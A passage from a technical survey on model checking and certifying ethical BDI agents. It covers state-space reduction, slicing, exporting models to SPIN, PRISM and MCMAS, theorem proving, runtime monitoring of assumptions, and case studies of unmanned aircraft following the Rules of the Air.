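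The paper reports these simulations but no model checking. Dennis's 2024 manual does not list Jason among the languages in the MCAPL distribution, so anyone who wanted to model check the arbiter would first have to add a Jason interpreter or rewrite the arbiter in a supported language. The search could be small. In the smoke example, each of the four agents has one suggestion and three possible recommendations, which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Their replies can arrive in 24 orders, giving 1,944 cases in total.

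Such a check could establish that the arbiter never chooses a "maybe" over a "yes", but not that the chosen action is the least bad one, because the arbiter doesn't have enough information to compare the options. In the 2018 proposal, the evidential reasoners assess the options the system is considering. In the Jason version, each agent judges only its own suggestion, so the safety agent cannot object when the privacy agent proposes telling the teenager and nobody else.

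## Ways to check larger agents

The smoke governor's 1,944 cases would be easy to search, but real measurements could produce about 2.1 billion combinations of inputs for the NAO's choice among five tasks. AJPF explored about seven states a second in the three-task check. At that speed, checking the five-task choice would take more than nine years, even if each combination took only one state. Verifiers therefore have to shrink the search, reuse its results, or use a different tool.

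### Giving the checker fewer inputs

Replacing numbers with comparisons can remove the most cases from the check. Suppose the NAO's verification environment supplied the person's distance from danger in whole centimetres, from 0 to 300. Two tasks would then have 301² = 90,601 combinations of distances. The decision module's choice depends only on which task is better for the person or whether they are equal, so three cases are enough. The NAO study already used comparisons instead of distances, so its check left out the code that compares the distances.

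Verifiers can also merge inputs that differ only in the order of the options. AJPF explored 65,536 ways of attaching outcomes to the e-puck engine's four actions. The engine doesn't use the names of the actions, so "a₁ is harmless and a₂ causes a collision" poses the same problem as the reverse. If the environment supplied each group of four outcomes in only one order, 3,876 cases would remain. A check that took two hours might then take about seven minutes.

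The same idea could make a four-task check of the NAO feasible. The environment could always number the tasks from best to worst by waiting time or walking distance, whichever applies. This would reduce the realistic combinations for four tasks from 3.3 million to about 138,000. The two-task check averaged about 11 states per combination. At that rate, four tasks would need about 1.5 million states, slightly fewer than in the three-task check that AJPF completed in about three days. Five tasks would still take most of a year.

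After merging, the check no longer covers faults that depend on the order of the list. If the environment always listed the e-puck's actions from least to most harmful, an engine that failed to examine the last action would pass. The verifier also has to write more properties. When the tasks can arrive in any order, a formula about t1 and t2 covers every pair, but with a fixed order, four tasks need 12 formulas for each law.

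In a system of several agents, the order of their messages adds more cases to check. If the arbiter in the smoke example just stores the four replies until it has them all, the 24 possible orders lead to the same result. Partial order reduction detects such independent steps and explores only one order, which would leave 81 cases. JPF already uses it. *State Space Reduction for Model Checking Agent Programs* (Jongmans, Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, 2012) implements it for GOAL agents together with slicing, which removes irrelevant parts of a program. The paper reports savings in line with those in traditional model checking.

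For larger groups, Dennis and colleagues recommend checking one agent at a time and combining the results by deduction. Two agents with 1,000 states each may have a million states together, but checking them separately covers only 2,000. For the robot that accompanies a person through radiation, one check could establish that the safety agent recommends a warning whenever it believes the radiation is high. Another could establish which recommendations the arbiter follows. The combined conclusion is valid only if anything one agent's check assumes about another agent is established by that other agent's own check.

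### Slicing away irrelevant plans

Slicing shortens the program itself. *State-Space Reduction Techniques in Agent Verification* (Bordini, Fisher and colleagues) introduced an early version of slicing for AgentSpeak. *Slicing Agent Programs for more Efficient Verification* (Winikoff, Dennis and Fisher, 2019) adapts the method to Gwendolen and makes it more precise.

One of their test programs is a cruise control, for which they checked that the car accelerates only when it believes accelerating is safe. The method first builds a graph of the program, with arrows showing which steps can follow or trigger one another and which changes of belief can affect a guard. It deletes whatever the agent can never reach, then marks the steps that could affect the property, including every acceleration and every change of belief that could influence whether the agent later accelerates. Finally, it replaces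 the unmarked steps with "skip", which does nothing, and removes the resulting empty plans where this is safe. For example, it removes the plan that brakes when the driver brakes, because that plan cannot make the car accelerate.

| Program | Plans before | Plans after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 9 | 6 | 12.4 seconds | 5.3 seconds |
| Satellites | 35 | 24 | about 38 minutes | about 27 minutes |

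For the satellites, the number of states fell from 117,554 to 67,670. The older method also left 24 plans but saved no time, because it could only keep or delete a whole plan, while the new one can empty part of a plan. Winikoff and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which the older method cut running time by 61%. These savings are useful but small compared with the growth when the NAO goes from two tasks to three.

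Slicing would probably save less in a check of an ethical choice. Waiting time can influence which task the NAO selects, so a slice for the human-safety property must keep the rule about waiting time, even though the property should hold whatever that rule does. In Ethan, the planner supplies the plans that matter most during the run, so a method that analyses the program beforehand cannot remove them. The Ethan properties also rely on rules such as `others_violate`. Winikoff and colleagues leave handling such rules properly to future work, and they had to replace a rule with its definition before slicing the cruise control program.

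A slice is valid only for the property that produced it, so each new property may need another. The slice is also a different program from the one that will control the vehicle, so a result about the slice applies to the full program only if slicing never removes anything relevant. Winikoff and colleagues explain why they believe it never does, but leave the formal proof to later work. They also carried out the first and last stages of the process by hand.

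### Building the model once

AJPF normally rebuilds its model of the agent's behaviour for every property. In 2013, Dennis and colleagues showed how to save this model and pass it to SPIN or PRISM. *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* (Dennis, Fisher and Webster, 2018) develops the method further.

Building the picture is slow because each step can take a lot of computation. When an agent perceives something, looks for applicable plans and selects one, the interpreter may execute a large amount of Java bytecode, the low-level instructions into which Java programs are compiled. Every instruction has to pass through two virtual machines, one on top of the other. AJPF also re-evaluates every statement in the property, such as "the leader believes that something bad has happened", each time the interpreter completes a step.

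The exported model contains only numbered states, a list of the statements true in each, and the possible moves between them. SPIN turns the model into a compiled C program and searches it in seconds.

The team tested the method on an agent that assigns positions to four satellites. The basic property was that the agent never believes something bad has happened. To make the property harder to check, they added assumptions, for example that whenever the agent has told a satellite its position, the agent eventually believes the satellite is maintaining that position. The table shows the total times for three of the six properties.

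| Property | AJPF alone, 2013 | With SPIN, 2013 | AJPF alone, 2018 | With SPIN, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assumptions | 5 min 25 s | 5 min 19 s | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 21 s |
| Four assumptions | 9 min 22 s | 8 min 37 s | 22 min 14 s | 22 min 10 s |
| Five assumptions | Failed | 9 min 13 s | Failed | 22 min 27 s |

The first paper reported that the export was marginally more efficient, and the second that it was marginally less efficient, so it makes little difference to the time needed to check a single property. However, it makes possible some checks that AJPF cannot complete alone. With five assumptions, AJPF ran out of memory for nested calls while building the property's automaton, but SPIN checked the same property in 24 seconds once it had the model.

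Reusing one model to check several properties saves the most time. In the 2018 experiment, AJPF alone took about 80 minutes to check the first five properties one after another. The model built for the sixth property contains every statement that the other five mention, so it could have been used to check all six. Building it took 22 minutes and SPIN's six searches took just over a minute in total, so checking all six this way would have taken about 23 minutes.

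Exporting the model once suits ethical choices, which often require checking many formulas about the same agent. Covering the whole plan order for four principles takes up to 15 formulas, which could all be checked on a single exported model. For the NAO with three tasks, checking the three laws took 213 hours in total. If AJPF spent most of that time building the model, as it did for the satellites, a single export could have saved about two thirds of it. But AJPF still has to complete the search once, so exporting doesn't help when an agent's model is too large to build.

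PRISM adds probabilities, as in the calculations for the e-puck grid. In a simpler example, an unmanned aircraft has a radar that detects a possible collision 90% of the time. The Gwendolen program contains no probabilities. The verification environment supplies them, and AJPF attaches them to the moves in the model:

```
state 3:
    0.9 -> state 4     (the radar reports the collision)
    0.1 -> state 11    (the radar misses it)
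```

PRISM calculated that the aircraft takes evasive action with a probability of 0.9, as expected. In a more complex version from 2013, a navigation system could also instruct the aircraft to land or change its heading, and the probability dropped to 0.3. A yes-or-no check would show only that the aircraft sometimes fails to evade. In the 2018 study, the exported models had 16 to 408 states and took AJPF 1 to 19 seconds to generate and PRISM about 1.3 seconds to check.

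Exporting also loses a shortcut. When AJPF checks that an event eventually happens, it can stop exploring a branch once the event occurs, but a model for general use has to include the states that come after it. The smallest aircraft model had 16 states when exported and only 4 when AJPF checked a similar property itself. A regulator might also have to approve two tools instead of one, which Dennis and colleagues warn can be expensive. They argue that the link between the model and the running code remains strong because AJPF builds the model from that code automatically.

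### Modelling the agent in another checker

Some researchers leave out the agent's code and describe its decisions directly in the language of a faster checker. *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (Abeywickrama et al., 2023) does this for two teams of people and unmanned aircraft in a disaster area, using MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems. The model has 11 agents: three aircraft, three "bronze" commanders who monitor the video feeds, two "silver" commanders who assign tasks, two planning programs and the environment. It has about 7 × 10³⁸ reachable states, and MCMAS processed the model and its 31 formulas in 9.5 seconds.

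MCMAS can do this because it represents large sets of states with compact diagrams of yes-or-no tests instead of visiting states one by one. A single test for "the battery is low" can stand for every state in which that is true, whatever the other agents are doing. The total is huge largely because the agents' state counts are multiplied together. Eleven independent agents with about 3,400 states each would be enough to produce it, so the total is a poor measure of how complicated each agent's ethical reasoning is.

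In one of the dilemmas, an aircraft loses contact with its server for a long time. It can keep waiting, crash into an empty field if there is one, or risk hitting infrastructure, other aircraft, animals or people. The engineer gives each action a single consequence with a utility, and a utilitarian aircraft may take only the actions with the highest one. The formulas for this choice have the form

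AG(consequences_set1 → AX actions_set1)

where AG means "always, on every path" and AX means "in every next state". Whenever the model has reached a particular assessment of the consequences, it must move on to the matching list of permitted actions.

This is a weaker requirement than the ranking properties for Ethan. It checks that the model links an assessment to the right list but doesn't compare the chosen action with every alternative. The utilities are also fixed in advance, whereas a search over anonymous plans tries every combination of violations. But the MCMAS study covers questions that the Ethan and NAO checks leave out, such as who is in control. For example, a bronze commander may take manual control only if the aircraft is neither avoiding an emergency nor running out of battery. Unlike AJPF's property language, MCMAS can also express that everyone in a team knows a fact and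 knows that the others know it.

The model is made by hand, so the result does not cover the running code. Abeywickrama and colleagues present their method as a way to improve a design, and contrast it with the work of Dennis and others, who check implemented programs. The model also assumes that agents can observe one another's actions instantly, which agents in real teams often cannot do.

Other tools translate the agent program into a model automatically. For the early AgentSpeak checks, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues translated programs into either SPIN's input language or Java (*Verifying multi-agent programs by model checking*, 2006). A newer tool, CAN-verify, accepts programs in a BDI language called CAN and encodes them as bigraphs, which are graphs that represent both where things are and how they are connected. Rules for rewriting the graphs reproduce the steps of the reasoning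 cycle, so the tool can explore every execution. Its examples include unmanned aircraft and patrol robots, but they concern whether agents complete their tasks, not how they choose between ethical principles.

### Proving instead of searching

*Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) avoids the search by applying theorem proving to ethics. It uses GDT4MAS, a framework by two of the paper's co-authors, Bruno Mermet and Gaële Simon. The designer describes an agent as a tree of goals and subgoals, and specifies in logic what each goal achieves. The framework then generates many small statements that must be true if the agent is correct, and an automatic theorem prover tries to prove each one.

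To add ethics, they write each moral rule as a condition together with the values that the agent may choose when the condition holds. An ethical rule puts the moral rules in order of priority. Suppose that both of two moral rules apply, that the more important one allows the values in set S₁, and that the other allows those in S₂. The agent's choice v must then satisfy

v ∈ S₁, and if S₁ ∩ S₂ ≠ ∅, then v ∈ S₁ ∩ S₂.

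The agent always obeys the more important rule and also obeys the other if it can. If only one rule applies, it obeys that one.

In their example, agent C has to tell A and B why a meeting date doesn't suit it. It has four possible answers, a₁ to a₄, and a₁ is the truth. Answers a₁ and a₃ would hurt A, and a₄ would hurt B. One moral rule requires C to tell the truth, but the rule against hurting people has priority. C must therefore give B the answer a₁, which is true and wouldn't hurt B. It must give A either a₂ or a₄, the only answers that wouldn't hurt A, even though both are untrue. The prover has to show that C's behaviour always satisfies these conditions.

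The advantage is clearer in their version of the trolley problem, where the numbers of people on the two tracks are variables. A proof covers every pair of numbers, while a model checker that used the numbers themselves would need an upper limit on them. But a verifier could often avoid the limit by replacing the numbers with comparisons, because the agent's choice depends only on which track has more people and whether the other track is empty.

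Proof also has drawbacks. The designer must write the agent as a tree of goals with exact logical conditions, so an existing Gwendolen or Python program would need a new specification, and the proof would apply to that specification. A failed proof is also hard to interpret because, as Boissier and colleagues point out, the agent may be wrong or the prover may have missed a proof that exists. Their treatment handles only two moral rules at a time, and they give no proof times for the ethical examples, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a long ethical policy.

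### Recent tools and learned components

*Composable Verification Pipelines for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mendez and Brännström, 2026) describes a checker built from small functions that users can connect in different ways. The user supplies a set of rules and a trajectory, which is a finite sequence of states and actions. A rule might be that an action causes some effect or that a condition prevents an action. The checker tests every step of the trajectory against every rule. It always finishes, because the trajectory and the set of rules are both finite.

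Its examples concern misinformation and emotional reasoning rather than ethical choice, but it could still be useful for ethical agents. The NAO's ethical black box already logs each decision, and a similar checker could search the log for violations after each mission. The computation needed would grow with the length of the log instead of the number of possible situations. But the log contains only what has already happened, so finding no violations would not show what the robot would do in an emergency it has never met.

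Learned components are harder to check when their possible outputs can't all be listed. If an image classifier can send an agent one of five labels, the verification environment can try all five, right or wrong, regardless of how the classifier works. But many agents based on large language models store their understanding of the world as text, as Agiollo and Omicini describe. Nobody can list every text such a model might produce, so the environment has no finite set of inputs to try.

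A designer could require the language model to pick from a fixed list of plans. The search would then be finite, but if the checker allowed the model to pick any plan, the model would pick the worst one in some branches and the ethical properties would fail. The agent could pass if the language model only proposed plans and a separate, programmed component ranked them. AJPF could check that component for every combination of labels, but it could not check whether the labels were right, as with Ethan's planner.

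Checking the learned component directly would require other tools. Abeywickrama and colleagues note that MCMAS does not support machine-learning models, although researchers have built initial tools for verifying neural networks. Agiollo and Omicini organise their 2025 survey around six questions, such as which part of a BDI agent is learned, how it learns and whether its software is available. None of the questions is about whether anyone has verified the agents' choices, ethical or otherwise.

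### Choosing a remedy

Several of these methods work well together. For example, a verifier could reduce the inputs first, then build one model in AJPF and check many ethical properties in SPIN.

| Situation | Suitable remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs include distances or other numbers | Replace them with comparisons | The check leaves out the code that compares them |
| Many options differ only in name or position | Supply them in one fixed order | The check can miss faults that depend on order |
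| Much of the program has nothing to do with the property | Slice it | Each property may need its own slice |
| One agent must satisfy many properties | Export one model to SPIN | AJPF must still build the whole model |
| Sensors or actions are unreliable in known proportions | Export to PRISM | The result depends on the estimated probabilities |
| The system is a large team and still at the design stage | Model it in MCMAS | The result does not cover the final code |
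| Quantities have no natural upper limit | Prove the property | The agent needs a full logical specification |
| Only records of past behaviour are available | Check the recorded trajectories | The result does not cover other runs |

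## What a passed check is evidence for

When a check passes, the verifier can give an aviation regulator the agent program, a formula and a description of the verification environment. The pass is only part of the evidence the regulator needs to decide whether the aircraft may fly.

### The exact guarantee

For an agent program P, a verification environment E and a property φ, a pass means that

every run in runs(P, E) satisfies φ

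where runs(P, E) contains every run that P can produce when E supplies its inputs. The property refers to what the agent believes, intends and does, so the guarantee is relative to the agent's beliefs. In *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021) put the result in words: the agent always tries to meet its requirements, and never deliberately chooses an option that it believes leads to an unsafe state.

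For the aircraft with failed brakes, a pass on a complete set of ranking properties means that the agent never chooses a plan if it believes a less serious one is available. People may still get hurt. For the aircraft to do what its policy requires in the real world, several other conditions must hold, and each needs its own evidence:

| Condition | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|
| The formula expresses the requirement | Review by pilots or other experts, scenario properties |
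| The real inputs are among those the environment supplies | An unconstrained environment, or monitors during operation |
| The sensors produce true beliefs | Sensor trials, calculations with PRISM |
| The planner labels its plans correctly | Simulations of its plans, to compare the outcomes with the labels |
| The simulator predicts well, if the agent uses one | Comparison of logged predictions with what happened |
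| The controllers carry out the choice | Established certification methods, flight simulation |
| The model checker and the interpreter are sound | Formal assessment of the tools, a second checker |

Suppose that the formula, the environment and the tools are sound, and that the sensors, planner and controllers fail during a flight with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. The probability that the aircraft departs from its policy is then at most

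p₁ + p₂ + p₃

even if the failures tend to occur together. The agent's decisions add nothing to this sum, because the check has ruled out a wrong choice from true beliefs and correct labels. A pass is therefore most valuable when the other components are already reliable.

Sensor errors can easily account for most of the total chance of failure. *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a 2011 technical report by Webster, Fisher and colleagues, uses PRISM to study an aircraft whose sensor detects an oncoming object 95% of the time. The probability that the aircraft always took evasive action when it should was only 87%. This is probably lower than 95% because a run can include several encounters, and the sensor has to detect the object in each one. Two encounters would give 0.95² ≈ 90%, and three would give 0.95³ ≈ 86%. For comparison, the report cites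 a certification requirement that a single catastrophic failure occur no more than once in 10⁹ flying hours.

If a neural network interprets the sensor data, engineers can work backwards from the safety property to an assumption about the network's outputs. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) analyses the rest of the system to find the weakest such assumption, which restricts the outputs no more than is necessary for the property to hold. Engineers can use this assumption to train and test the network, and a monitor can check the network's outputs against it during operation.

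### An unmanned aircraft and the Rules of the Air

In their 2011 study of formal methods for certification, Webster and colleagues tried to produce evidence that a regulator could use. They selected three of the British Rules of the Air:

- When two aircraft approach head-on, each must turn right.
- Near an aerodrome, an aircraft must make all turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- An aircraft must not taxi without permission.

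The team made a model by hand for SPIN and also wrote a Gwendolen agent with 44 plans, which they checked in AJPF. The model and the agent both satisfied all three rules.

Translating even these short rules required judgement. When an aircraft meets another head-on near an aerodrome, one rule requires it to turn right and another requires it to turn left. In the SPIN version of the left-turn rule, the team exempted an aircraft that has an object approaching. The exemption is sensible, but it isn't in the rule as they quote it, so a regulator would have to approve the team's reading of the rule as well as the result.

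The team introduced a typical programming error to see whether AJPF would detect it. They removed the priority of avoiding collisions over following the route, so the agent began to turn right and then turned left to get back on course. They found the fault when they checked the head-on rule.

The team then gave the agent permission to break that rule. If an oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and a right turn would make a collision more likely. The new agent turns left in this case, as a pilot with good judgement, or "airmanship", would. Since the new agent would fail the original formula, the team replaced that formula with three, one for each belief the agent might have about the other aircraft: that it intends to turn left, that it intends to turn right, or that its intention is unknown. The agent passed all three.

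The team reasonably adapted the requirement to the agent's new behaviour, but a regulator who saw only the word "passed" would not know that the agent sometimes breaks the written rule. Webster and colleagues say that compliance with the Rules of the Air is evidence for certification but is not sufficient by itself.

### Adding a flight simulator

*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, a 2014 follow-up by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, extended the work to 23 properties. Seven come from the Rules of the Air, and most of the others express airmanship, which the team learned about by interviewing experts. For example, the agent must know its fuel level before it starts to taxi. For most of the properties, the paper also explains what else must be true for the formula to capture the requirement.

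These explanations matter, because some formulas cover only a small part of a rule. Three different rules about avoiding other aircraft, including the duty to turn right, all became the same formula:

□(B(exec, intruderAircraft) → ◇B(exec, flightPhase(emergencyAvoid)))

The formula requires that whenever the agent, `exec`, believes there is an intruder aircraft, it eventually believes it has entered the emergency avoidance phase. The formula contains no right turn or deadline. Webster and colleagues assume that the planner then produces a route to the right and that the flight control system follows it. Someone would have to verify both assumptions separately before claiming that the aircraft obeys the rule.

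Another rule requires the aircraft to stay at least 500 feet from other aircraft, which yes-or-no percepts cannot express. The team therefore built a verification environment with a simple physical model, in which the aircraft and a head-on intruder have positions, headings and speeds. They varied the sensor's range from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre steps, and the agent kept the required distance every time.

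They compared this model with a detailed flight simulator. With a sensor range of 20,000 feet, the aircraft came within 1,129 feet of the intruder in the model but within 820 feet in the simulator, partly because the modelled aircraft changed its heading instantly. Adding a realistic turning rate reduced the model's distance to 929 feet, still 109 feet more than in the simulator. Both versions of the model therefore made the manoeuvre look safer than the simulator did. At this sensor range, even the simulator's distance is well above 500 feet. With a shorter range the aircraft turns later, so a regulator should ask whether the margin above 500 feet is still larger than the model's error.

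The physical model also covers fewer situations, since it has only one intruder, which always approaches head-on at the same altitude. Webster and colleagues warn that a more detailed environment can leave out inputs that a simpler one would cover. They suggest using several environments with different levels of detail.

The simulator exposed an error in the model, and the model checker found one in the agent that simulated flights had missed. The agent received a fuel reading at three points in its mission but deleted the old reading at only two of them. It could therefore hold two different beliefs about its fuel and approve a route it did not have enough fuel to fly. The simulated aircraft had always carried plenty of fuel, so the outdated belief had never caused trouble. After the team corrected the program, AJPF verified the property in just under two hours.

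### Detecting when the assumptions fail

In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out that nobody can establish assumptions about the environment until the environment is fixed, and propose monitoring these assumptions after deployment. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes monitors that detect when an earlier verification result no longer applies.

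Ferrando and colleagues generate the monitor and the verification environment from the same source, a method they introduced in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (2018). In the 2021 version, the designer writes the assumptions in a small language. For the cruise control whose driver supposedly accelerates only when it is safe, the assumption is

```
when car believes driver_accelerates it believes safe
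```

A compiler turns this into a trace expression, which is a formal description of the permitted sequences of events. Another program uses the trace expression to generate the Java environment for AJPF. During operation, the monitor follows the same trace expression and receives a message whenever a belief appears or disappears or the agent acts. A short drive might produce these events:

| Event | Monitor's response |
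|---|---|
| `safe` appears | Permitted |
| `driver_accelerates` appears | Permitted, because `safe` holds |
| `safe` disappears | Violation, because the driver is still accelerating |

The car has left the conditions covered by the check. For the trace expressions used here, the monitor can run continuously because the work per event does not grow with the length of the drive. Using a single source also prevents designers from verifying the agent under one set of assumptions and monitoring another, but an error in the compiler could affect both the check and the monitor.

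The order of events can cause false alarms. If the driver stops accelerating just as the road becomes unsafe, and the monitor receives the change in `safe` first, it reports a violation even though the final combination of beliefs is permitted.

False beliefs are a more serious problem. Monitoring usually presumes that the system supplies all the necessary information, but faulty sensors can break this presumption, as *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) points out. Ferrando and colleagues' monitor receives the beliefs that the sensor software produces, so if a faulty sensor reports that accelerating is safe when it is not, the events still fit the assumption and the monitor raises no alarm.

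If an alarm occurs during testing, Ferrando and colleagues would have the developers correct the assumption and repeat the check. After deployment, they suggest involving a human or a failsafe system. In *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, Costantini (2020) proposes agents that check selected properties of their own behaviour at regular intervals and carry out a repair if one fails, possibly by replacing a software component. Costantini considers such checks necessary for agents that learn, because nobody can fully predict what rules and goals they will acquire.

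*An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions*, by Alves, Dennis and Fisher, describes a road vehicle design that hands difficult choices to a human. In one example, the car has a green light, but a pedestrian is hurrying across the road and another car is close behind. The two plans have equal utility, so the ethical agent warns the human driver to take over. The driver may not react before the pedestrian reaches the car's path. The paper does not implement or verify the design.

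The aircraft with failed brakes has even less time and no safe default. Its designers could include a second, simpler agent that has passed the check in an unconstrained environment, and have it take over when the monitor raises an alarm. The second agent's pass would not depend on the assumption that had just failed.

### Would testing be enough?

Engineers already test aircraft thoroughly, but model checking is still useful, partly because a BDI program can run in so many ways. Suppose each goal has two plans and the agent tries the other plan if the first fails, much as Ethan does. Each lowest-level plan is a single action that can succeed or fail, and every higher plan has two subgoals.

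If s and f are the numbers of successful and failed runs for a subgoal, a plan made of two such subgoals has s² successful runs and f + sf failed ones. Calling these p and q, the goal above has 2p + 2qp successful runs and 2q² failed ones, since the agent can start with either plan. The totals grow very quickly:

| Levels of goals | Goals | Plans | Runs if no action fails | Runs if any action can fail |
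|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 552 |
| 3 | 21 | 42 | 128 | about 27 billion |

A program with 42 plans is about the size of Webster and colleagues' 2011 aircraft agent. No test team could try 27 billion runs, but a model checker may not have to follow each one separately, because many runs pass through the same states.

But good testers choose cases that exercise each plan or each important combination of conditions, rather than trying to cover every run. A test in which the aircraft approached its destination with too little fuel might well have revealed the outdated fuel belief. Costantini, drawing on earlier work by Wallace, replies that testing is incomplete by nature because people can hardly identify all the critical scenarios. This is persuasive for the fuel fault, since nobody had thought of that test.

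For some ethical choices, model checking differs little from testing. Four landing sites give 16 combinations, and an engineer could simply run the agent on each. Model checking is more useful when the outcome depends on the order of events or on which plans have already failed. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that their check of the 500-foot rule for a single sensor range resembles a test because the program has only one possible run, although the checker examines every state in that run.

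Testing also covers parts that the checker leaves out. No check in AJPF would have revealed that the modelled aircraft turned too sharply, and in the NAO study only the physical trials exercised the code that compares distances. The two methods find different faults, so neither can replace the other.

### Good reasons, bad outcomes

An aircraft can injure somebody even when its agent chose the best option according to its beliefs. A guarantee that the agent chooses this way therefore reduces the risk of bad outcomes only together with evidence about the sensors, planner and controllers. It can also help investigators after an accident. If they find a false belief in the agent's records, they can examine the sensors first. If the agent's beliefs and the planner's labels were correct and it still made the wrong choice, the check must have missed something.

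This reply doesn't help when an early harmless move leaves only bad options, as happened to the robot on the grid. To rule that out, the verifier needs properties or simulations that cover the outcome of a whole mission.

Some critics may also object to calling an agent ethical just because it follows a ranking, and they have a good case. A ranking property would pass even if the policy valued people's lives by age. Germany's ethics code for automated vehicles, which Alves and colleagues use as a guide, prohibits biased distinctions between people in unavoidable accidents. It also states that nobody can program a genuine choice between human lives in a way that is ethically beyond question.

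Defenders of the method can answer that a pass supports the narrower claim that the agent follows a particular policy, which people wrote and remain responsible for. A certificate should therefore name the policy and its version and list the scenario properties the agent passed, rather than simply call the agent ethical. It would help if the people affected approved the policy, but they may approve rules without foreseeing their effects, as happened in the smart home example.

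### What regulators accept

Fisher, Collins and colleagues describe certification in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* as verifying a system against essential requirements set by a regulator. British guidance from 2010 required unmanned aircraft to be at least as safe as manned aircraft, to behave equivalently and to be transparent to other airspace users. The International Civil Aviation Organization went further in 2011 and considered a remote pilot essential for any unmanned aircraft that flies near other civil aircraft. Webster and colleagues therefore assumed in 2014 that a remote pilot could always override their agent. They still saw a need to certify the agent, because an aircraft that loses contact with its pilot has to make its own decisions for a while.

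DO-178C, a 2011 standard for airborne software, allows formal methods. It gives them more attention than its predecessor did and has a separate supplement on them. But Webster and colleagues expected that regulators such as the American and British aviation authorities could not accept AJPF's results as evidence until it had gone through tool qualification, a rigorous assessment of whether a tool's results are reliable enough for certification.

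Representatives of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation helped write principles for autonomous robots in 2021. According to Luckcuck and colleagues, these principles call for autonomous components to be as transparent and verifiable as possible. Their 2022 design for nuclear robots would let an inspector question the BDI agent directly. For example, the inspector might ask why the robot can't go to a waypoint. The agent would try out the instruction to go there internally, without moving, and a separate component would explain that the waypoint is too close to a drum of radioactive waste. Each question covers only one situation, so these dry runs could complement an AJPF check but not replace it. The paper leaves building the system to later work.

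A more recent paper, *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025), proposes a way to keep evidence up to date. It uses assurance cases, which are structured arguments that link each claim about a system's safety to the evidence for it. Labels can connect each claim to a verification result or a monitor. If a monitor detects that an assumption has failed, the software reopens the claims that depend on it. After a software update, engineers classify each claim as valid, invalid or uncertain and decide which checks to repeat, considering each check's importance for safety and the resources it requires.

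The conditions in the table at the start fit this format well. A pass in AJPF would support the claim that the agent follows its policy, and further claims would cover the sensors, planner and controllers. If the designers changed the rank of a principle, somebody would have to repeat the check before the claim about the policy was supported again.

So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that applies before deployment. They demonstrate it on a robot that patrols a nuclear storage site, slowing down when radiation exceeds one threshold and stopping when it exceeds a higher one. Their tool automatically rewrites the argument when results from PRISM change, but engineers have to link results from the other model checker by hand. The robot's decisions are represented in models written for these two checkers, so the demonstration includes no BDI program or AJPF result.
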